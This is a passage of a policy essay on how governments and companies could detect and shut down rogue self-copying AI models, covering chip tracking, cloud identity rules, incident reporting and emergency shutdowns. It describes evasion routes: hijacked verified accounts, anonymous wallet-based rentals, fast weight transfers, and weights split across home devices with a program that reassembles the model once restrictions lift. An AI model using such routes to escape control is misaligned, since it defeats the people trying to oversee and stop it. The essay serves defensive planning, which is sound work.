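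An electricity supplier sees only a building's total power use, which would rarely reveal a single AI copy. Large data centres also have backup generators, commonly with fuel for a day or more, so cutting their power works quickly only if the operator helps. An operator willing to help can switch off the right machine without the supplier.

Internet providers can quarantine infected home networks. This worked well against Mirai, but few providers have a system for doing it. Disconnection stops an AI copy whose weights are split across machines in different homes. A copy with all its weights on one machine would keep running, but it couldn't spread or earn money until it was back online.

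### Knowing who rents the chips

Most of these measures work better if someone has recorded who is using the hardware. Few laws require such records, and lawmakers wrote most of the relevant laws to deal with China or accidents at AI companies. The table shows the situation as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Developers of the most powerful models report serious incidents |
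| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers report critical safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Passed, takes effect in January 2027 | Frontier developers report safety incidents |
| US due diligence rule for chip production | In force | Chip factories check who orders advanced chips |
| US cloud identity rule | Proposed in January 2024 | Cloud companies check who their foreign customers are |
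| Chip Security Act | Before Congress | Exporters make it possible to verify where advanced chips are |

The cloud identity rule would matter most for rogue copies. It would require every American company that rents out computing infrastructure to keep a written programme for identifying customers, which the law firm Blank Rome compares to the checks that banks make. Companies would have to find out whether customers and their ultimate owners were foreign, and verify the identities of those who were. The AGORA database of AI laws lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

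The proposal's duty to report foreigners who train large AI models came from a 2023 presidential order that Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. But Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) points out that the rule also implements a 2021 order about malicious cyber activity, so the identity checks could survive without the AI order. These checks would be more useful against rogue copies than the reporting duty, because a copy would mostly run a model and might never train one.

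Identity checks would be a real obstacle for a copy acting alone, since every model in AISI's tests failed a simulated check. The proposed rule would still leave two large gaps. A copy could claim to be American, because the rule requires full verification only for foreign customers, or it could use a hijacked account whose owner the company had already verified.

Renters can also use Akash, an online market where owners rent out spare servers. It is designed to require a cryptocurrency wallet instead of an account in a verified name. The owner of each server can still end the rental, but has no customer name to give the police. An American rule would be hard to apply to such a market because the sellers are in many countries.

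The checks already in force apply earlier in a chip's life. Miller & Chevalier, another law firm, describes a January 2025 rule that introduced a customer-vetting form and lists of approved companies for designing and packaging advanced chips. These checks help American officials control who can have such chips made, but they don't show who is using a finished chip later.

### Tracking the chips themselves

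The Chip Security Act would require tracking of advanced chips after export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. The act hasn't become law yet, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

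The strictest method under discussion uses location pings, in which a computer at a known address sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Replies to several computers narrow the area further, often enough to identify the country but not the building.

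The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, had called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine.

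Pings may never be compulsory, because the committee's version would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including inspections. ZDNet Korea reports that this version of the bill wouldn't force companies to add location tracking or remote shut-off. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the inspections need only be "periodic", which would give a smuggler time to move the chips before the inspectors came. She has no legal training, but this is a fair reading of the passage she quotes. The problem would be worse with a rogue copy, which wouldn't have to move heavy servers as a smuggler does. It could send its files to another machine within minutes and delete itself from the first.

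The act would also give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, which covers chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. It would not apply to a copy running on rented accelerators in Virginia or on a gaming card in an American home. Even for the chips it covers, the requirement is meant to show whether somebody has diverted them to a forbidden destination, so it would not reveal a rogue copy on a chip that is where its exporter said it would be.

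If the copies had bought smuggled chips, tracking would be most useful against the hidden clusters that METR thought the authorities could not shut down in practice. It would give investigators a starting point they currently lack. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, says that no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them.

### Early warning

Defenders can act sooner if the developer of an escaped model tells them about the escape. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both cover loss of control. The two differ a good deal in their definitions and deadlines.

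Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights. California allows 15 days for most incidents and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But California requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury or meets another of the law's tests, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A developer might therefore not have to report an escaped copy that quietly committed email fraud.

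Even five days is a long time, because the worm that Guan and colleagues built infected half of its test network in about that time. A prompt report would be much more useful against copies on television boxes, which might take months to become numerous.

The laws also cover only large models. California's applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ pose a systemic risk. By the usual formula, a 27-billion-parameter model would have to train on more than 600 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold and about 60 trillion to reach the EU's. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion. The small Qwen model that copied itself in Palisade's experiments is therefore almost certainly outside the Californian law and probably below the EU's threshold. Even if the laws covered it, its developer would be unlikely to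 know that a stranger's copy was spreading. The owner of an infected machine is the most likely to notice, but has no duty to report under any of these laws.

AI companies' policies once provided another kind of warning. Anthropic's first safety policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could replicate autonomously. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic reduced autonomous replication to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. They also report that OpenAI moved replication from the risks it tracks to a research category, where it no longer affects whether a model can be released.

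Anthropic's 2024 policy treated this level of autonomy as a step towards more serious dangers, including AI that greatly accelerates AI research. If a model reached it, the policy called for further testing but didn't automatically require new safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. It lists replication among the risks that could become severe but don't yet meet these criteria.

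Replication would come closer to meeting OpenAI's last criterion if some rogue copies would always survive, and would deserve a lower priority if defenders could clear them away, since it would then be easier to remedy. The change makes little difference to models that already need tight security because of their hacking or biological abilities, and none to open-weight models from developers that never had such a policy. But a company could now find that its model can replicate and still not have to tighten its safeguards.

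### Emergency shutdown

If a warning came too late, governments might consider cutting off hardware on a large scale. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the policy research institute RAND, examines three measures that the United States could conceivably take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. The study assumes an extreme case in which an AI has spread around the world, can function without human maintainers and is about to cause a catastrophe.

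The most drastic measure is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, which produces an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics. Each explosion would expose only about 100,000 square kilometres to a strong pulse, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the pulse to a tenth of its strength, and many data centres are built similarly. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. The pulse would probably damage the power grid more than the computers, so the AI might survive while people lost the means to fight it. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option.

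He also considered three ways to shut down the internet:

- *Routing.* The largest network companies could stop announcing how to reach the addresses they serve. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and all or nearly all would have to act together.
- *Domain names.* Twelve organisations, nine of them American, run the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. If they all switched off, most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
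- *Physical connections.* More than 1,000 exchange points and 600 submarine cables carry traffic between networks. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges and some groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but some would find another route.

Vermeer points out that an internet shutdown would contain the copies but not eradicate them, and people would then have to coordinate the clean-up without the internet. Copies that rely on a hosted model would stop, as would most that split a model across several machines, but copies running a whole model on one machine would continue. The shutdown would therefore be least effective against the copies that need the most capable hardware.

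Vermeer's third option is to release another AI to fight the first. One version, which he calls digital vermin, would spread widely and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. Another would hunt down copies and delete them. Both are speculative and could get out of control. But Vermeer sees one advantage for the hunter, which could use whole data centres while the rogue AI had to scavenge for computing power. The hardware argument therefore applies even if nobody switches anything off, because accelerators are scarce and defenders own nearly all of them.

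Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work, that planning with other countries beforehand would create better options, and that prevention is therefore essential. His pessimism doesn't necessarily apply to every rogue copy, because he deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres. The hardware argument relies on these measures, and he suggests that they would be preferable wherever defenders could identify specific targets.

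Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, includes those measures. He lists five things that an advanced AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electrical power. He then sorts responses into three classes:

- *Class 0* disrupts one data centre at most.
- *Class 1* shuts down groups of data centres, cloud regions or parts of the network.
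- *Class 2* shuts down critical infrastructure such as the power grid, which would probably harm billions of people by interrupting food, water and medical care.

He expects few cases in between, because an incident that had spread beyond one data centre would probably have reached far more than two or three. He also warns that Class 1 assumes the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can control, which might not be true of copies spread over consumer devices.

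Officials who rehearsed such a crisis wanted powers they didn't think the government had. For *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four two-hour exercises at RAND with about 50 current and former officials and analysts. The participants played members of the US National Security Council during a huge cyberattack and learned only in the second half that rogue AI agents were behind it. Until then, they couldn't agree on a response, because an attack by China might call for military preparations, while a rogue AI would call for China's help.

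The participants thought isolating suspect data centres was worth doing whoever was responsible. They also thought the government was poorly equipped to shut down robots, vehicles and industrial controls, and would need help from the companies that made and ran them. Because nobody in these exercises tried to isolate a real data centre, they are evidence only of what experienced people expected to find difficult.

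Governments have barely begun to plan for a loss of control over AI. In 2025, RAND found no clear thresholds for when such an event should trigger an emergency response, and recommended that governments track computing resources. The Future Society says that the United States has no federal plan for such a crisis, and that "reporting is not response". RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* surveyed 24 American experts in early 2025. They had limited optimism about most legal measures and grew more sceptical with each round of questions. No American legal power would reach a data centre in a country that refused to help. However, China's 2025 emergency plan does list AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

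### The cost to lawful users

Switching off a rogue copy's hardware costs little if defenders know which machines it is using. At the H100 price used earlier, a copy on two accelerators uses about $142 of computing a day. If defenders knew only that it was somewhere in a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, closing the whole site would cost about $7 million a day in rent. Customers could lose far more, especially if they included hospitals or banks.

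A cloud company that switched off every workload flagged by the imaginary detector described earlier would also stop about a hundred innocent customers' work for each copy it removed. It might accept that during a catastrophe, but probably not to stop a few copies committing fraud. Even OpenAI took weeks to stop its own agents, when doing so would have interrupted only a test.

Gruetzemacher suggests automatic circuit breakers for AI accidents, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. These would trigger before anyone could hesitate and would be easy to reset. If an AI is resisting removal, he thinks defenders should keep each restriction in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Such an AI could split its weights across many home devices and leave behind a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the model once the restrictions end.

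Defenders who feared that stored copies would start running again would have to keep the affected equipment shut down or replace it. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do either unless the damage had been close to existential. After a smaller outbreak, governments would probably restore service while some copies were still in storage, and rely on cloud companies and internet providers to catch any that restarted.
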